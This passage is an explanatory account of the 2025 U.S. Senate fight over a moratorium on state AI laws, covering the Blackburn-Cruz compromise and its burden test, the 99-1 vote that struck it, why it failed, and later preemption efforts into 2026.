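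### The five-year compromise

Blackburn was most concerned about laws against child sexual abuse material and laws protecting recording artists, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The compromise, amendment 2602 (Congressional Record, 2025), was meant to spare both. It would have barred a state that took a share of the new $500 million from enforcing its AI laws for five years, except for laws that met the terms of an exemption.

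The House text joined the conditions of its exemption with the "and" that Venzke objected to. The compromise used "or", so a generally applicable law could qualify even if its main purpose was not to help people deploy AI. The amendment gave as examples the common law and laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

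The end of the same sentence caused the difficulty because it let a generally applicable law address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and only "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law".

If Tennessee had taken the money and then tried to enforce the ELVIS Act against a company selling voice-cloning software, the company would have argued that the moratorium barred the case. Tennessee would have pointed to the words about protecting a person's voice. The court would then have had to decide whether the act placed an undue or disproportionate burden on AI, and the company would have won if it did.

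Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought the ELVIS Act would probably fail the burden test because it is aimed almost entirely at AI, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. They considered whether the test might apply only to the common law, the last item on the list, but decided it probably covered every item. A comma separates the test from the list, and a body of law as general as the common law is unlikely to burden AI disproportionately.

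*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the amendment. The institute argued that the new examples only spelled out what the moratorium had always exempted. It expected the abuse to come from states, which would stretch the exemption to cover laws that regulate AI under another name.

The amendment did not specify what a burden had to be proportionate to. If a court compared the burden on AI with the burden on other technologies, the ELVIS Act would have been at risk. If it instead compared the burden with the law's purpose, Tennessee would have had a good case, because it is hard to stop voice cloning without burdening the software that clones voices. The phrase about a law's "underlying purposes" favours Tennessee. It would also have been odd for Congress to name voice laws as an example of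 what it was sparing and then spare hardly any of them. Arnold and Bullock's reading is still natural, and they were surely right that companies would have gone to court over it.

Common Sense Media's June 30 letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) posted online, objected to the test. It argued that states had passed many of these laws precisely because algorithms and AI had created new problems, so the laws "burden AI systems by design". On this view, listing child safety among the exemptions did not help, since a law written to make chatbots safer for children necessarily burdens chatbots. The letter also said that states would have to prove that a law passed the test. Axios' *Blackburn AI pause deal off* (2025) described the amendment the same way, though the amendment's text did not assign the burden of proof to anyone.

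The signers' second complaint was that the text did not make clear whether a state that accepted the new money and later broke the pause could lose its original BEAD broadband grant too. They were right, because the clause that let NTIA take money back referred to "grant funds awarded" to such a state and did not limit these to the new $500 million.

They also argued that many states with AI laws and healthy budgets would turn the money down, which would leave the patchwork in place. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the warning that the compromise threatened safeguards "in all fifty states", because the states that refused the money would have kept their laws.

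Some critics thought the compromise was worse than the version it replaced. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, pointed out that even long-standing common law, such as negligence law, now had to pass the burden test. Most of the objections came from the left, but Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis also attacked the amendment on Bannon's show for a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Both statements are in *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, a June 30 press release from the Senate Commerce Committee.

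### The vote

The Senate spent June 30 and the following night on a "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before the final vote on a reconciliation bill. Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. That evening Blackburn pulled out of her agreement with Cruz less than 24 hours after making it, Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

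In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*, Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law before it blocked state laws. She evidently did not object to preemption in principle, since she described the Kids Online Safety Act as preemptive.

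Blackburn and Cantwell then offered amendment 2814, whose full text was "Strike section 40012." Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, co-sponsored it, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). A later page of the Congressional Record (2025) adds Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, and the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Andy Kim as co-sponsors.

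Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, Cruz called up the compromise to withdraw it. He told the Senate that Trump had described it as "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily if "the other side" had not backed out. He blamed outside interests, including China, California governor Gavin Newsom and Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union AFT. Then he suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, because many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

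Blackburn asked for a roll call anyway. In a short speech, she listed bills Congress had failed to pass, covering privacy and digital copies of people's voices and faces, and said the states had acted instead.

Voting opened at 4:09 a.m., and the result came at 4:24, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). The amendment passed 99–1, with Cruz voting to strike his own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. He did not speak on the amendment, and his reasons are unclear. He was one of three Republicans who voted against the wider bill at noon that day, so he was not protecting that bill.

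The amendment removed the whole section, including the $500 million. The Senate passed the budget bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version, and Trump signed it on July 4.

### Why the moratorium failed

Cruz had conceded before the roll call began. The 99–1 margin is therefore much less informative than the events that led him to concede.

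Cruz had few votes to spare. Andrews reported that four Republican senators, just enough to remove the moratorium with every Democrat's help, had opposed it vocally from the start. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributed the result to this small group's opposition, the Republicans' slim majority and united Democratic opposition. By the end, at least five Republicans (Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson, Collins and Murkowski) had criticised the original moratorium or co-sponsored the amendment to strike it. Cruz may still have been right that the compromise would have passed with Blackburn's support, since the other critics might have accepted it, but this can't be checked because he withdrew it without a vote.

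Opposition from state governments was unusually broad:

- **Attorneys general.** Forty of them, including those of two territories and the District of Columbia, wrote to Congress on May 16. The attorneys general of Colorado, Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont led the letter, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress* (2025).
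- **State legislators.** After the House vote, 260 lawmakers from all 50 states asked Congress to reject the provision. They were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, as Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* reported.
- **Governors.** Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also wrote to Congress. Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary, credited Blackburn with "leading the charge", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

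There is direct evidence that these officials mattered to Blackburn. On the Senate floor she said she regretted not finding a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and the House members who had raised concerns. She did not mention advocacy groups. On June 18 she had joined Cantwell for an online discussion with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Republican governors probably influenced other Republican senators more than the Democratic attorneys general did, because the governors' letter let senators oppose the moratorium without siding with the other party.

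State pressure does not explain every Republican's position. Hawley and Murkowski opposed the moratorium, although the attorneys general of their states, Missouri and Alaska, did not sign the May letter. Tillis voted to keep the moratorium even though North Carolina's attorney general had signed the letter. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators opposed the moratorium because they valued their own states' AI laws, and some because they disliked the risk to broadband grants.

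The moratorium also put the bill's final passage in the House at risk. The House had passed its version by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the members who said they would not vote for a final bill containing the moratorium. Senate Republicans therefore had a practical reason to drop it.

It is harder to judge what the advocacy groups achieved. In her account of the campaign, Cantwell stressed the groups' range, from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress. Parents whose children had died also appealed to lawmakers, and Demand Progress ran public campaigns. The groups certainly supplied arguments. In her withdrawal statement, Blackburn said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", which sounds like a response to the child-safety and artists' groups that had spent the day attacking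 the burden test. Cruz blamed outside pressure for the collapse, but he had a strong motive to blame someone other than his colleagues.

The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Their support did not win over the few Republicans Cruz needed.

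Opponents of the moratorium disagreed about what the 99-1 margin meant. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Gross (2025), in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, that it reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators in both parties. Writing for the Center for American Progress in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) attributed the defeat to vague drafting and the effort to make the ban fit the reconciliation rules, not to near-unanimous opposition among senators to a ban on state AI laws.

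Alvarez is more convincing about the margin. The 99 senators included Cruz, the moratorium's author, who had tried to avoid a recorded vote. Senators who favoured preemption had nothing to gain by voting to keep a provision he had given up, and Blackburn thought Congress should preempt the states later, with federal rules in place. The centre's caution is more credible because it had campaigned against the moratorium and could easily have claimed a landslide.

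But drafting was only part of the cause. Clearer exemptions might have kept Blackburn in the agreement, but they would not have met her demand that Congress pass its own protections first.

No known evidence connects U.S. PIRG to any senator's decision. Neither Blackburn nor Cruz mentioned the group on the floor. The June 30 press release from Cantwell and Markey quoted more than 20 organisations opposed to the compromise, including Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, but not U.S. PIRG. Any influence it had most plausibly came through the coalition. On June 27 and 28, Cantwell's office released statements and letters signed by hundreds of organisations and officials, and the June 25 letter that U.S. PIRG signed may have been among them. Even if it was, senators would have had little reason to notice U.S. PIRG's name near the end of a long list of signatories.

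### Later attempts at preemption

In September 2025, Cruz published a legislative framework for AI and a bill, the SANDBOX Act, that would let AI companies seek relief from federal rules. Alvarez noted that Cruz had also promised to bring back the moratorium. Outside budget reconciliation, the moratorium would need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democratic support.

In November, House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the attempt, and Trump endorsed a national standard on social media. The opposition quickly reassembled:

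- Demand Progress sent congressional leaders a letter dated November 19, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). More than 250 organisations signed it, well over the 140 or so on the June letter.
- More than 290 state lawmakers wrote the following week, according to MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*.
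- On November 25, 36 attorneys general did the same, as the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced.

The preemption language did not make it into the defense bill, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns on technology and money in politics.

On December 11, 2025, Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to publish a review of state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. Federal agencies were to pressure states by withholding money, including broadband funds, as Cruz had proposed in June. Bedayn (2025), in *Trump signs executive order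 to override AI regulations by states*, reported that the order also started work on a national framework that would override state laws, except those on child safety or state governments' own use of AI.

The order is weaker than the moratorium would have been. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so state officials could keep enforcing their AI laws unless a court stopped them or they gave in because of the loss of funds. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had warned in November that his state would sue if Trump signed the order.

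In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revived preemption in Congress by introducing the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups wrote against it on June 18, saying it would freeze the states' work on AI for three years. They also answered the patchwork argument more directly than the 2025 letters had, claiming that states had deliberately harmonised the few regulatory laws they had passed. Any such bill needs Democratic votes to pass the Senate, so a Democratic co-sponsor makes this one a more serious prospect than the 2025 moratorium in that respect.

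It is uncertain whether U.S. PIRG signed the letters of November 2025 and June 2026. Demand Progress named a handful of signers when it announced each letter, and U.S. PIRG was not among them. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), for example, named Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Children's Advocacy Institute, Friends of the Earth and the Tech Oversight Project. U.S. PIRG could well be among the more than 240 other signers of that letter, since it had signed all three of the Demand Progress letters from May to July 2025. It is not known to have made its own statement on the defense bill, the executive order or the Obernolte–Trahan bill.

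There is no sign that Congress had passed the Obernolte–Trahan bill, or any other general ban on state AI laws, by early December 2026.
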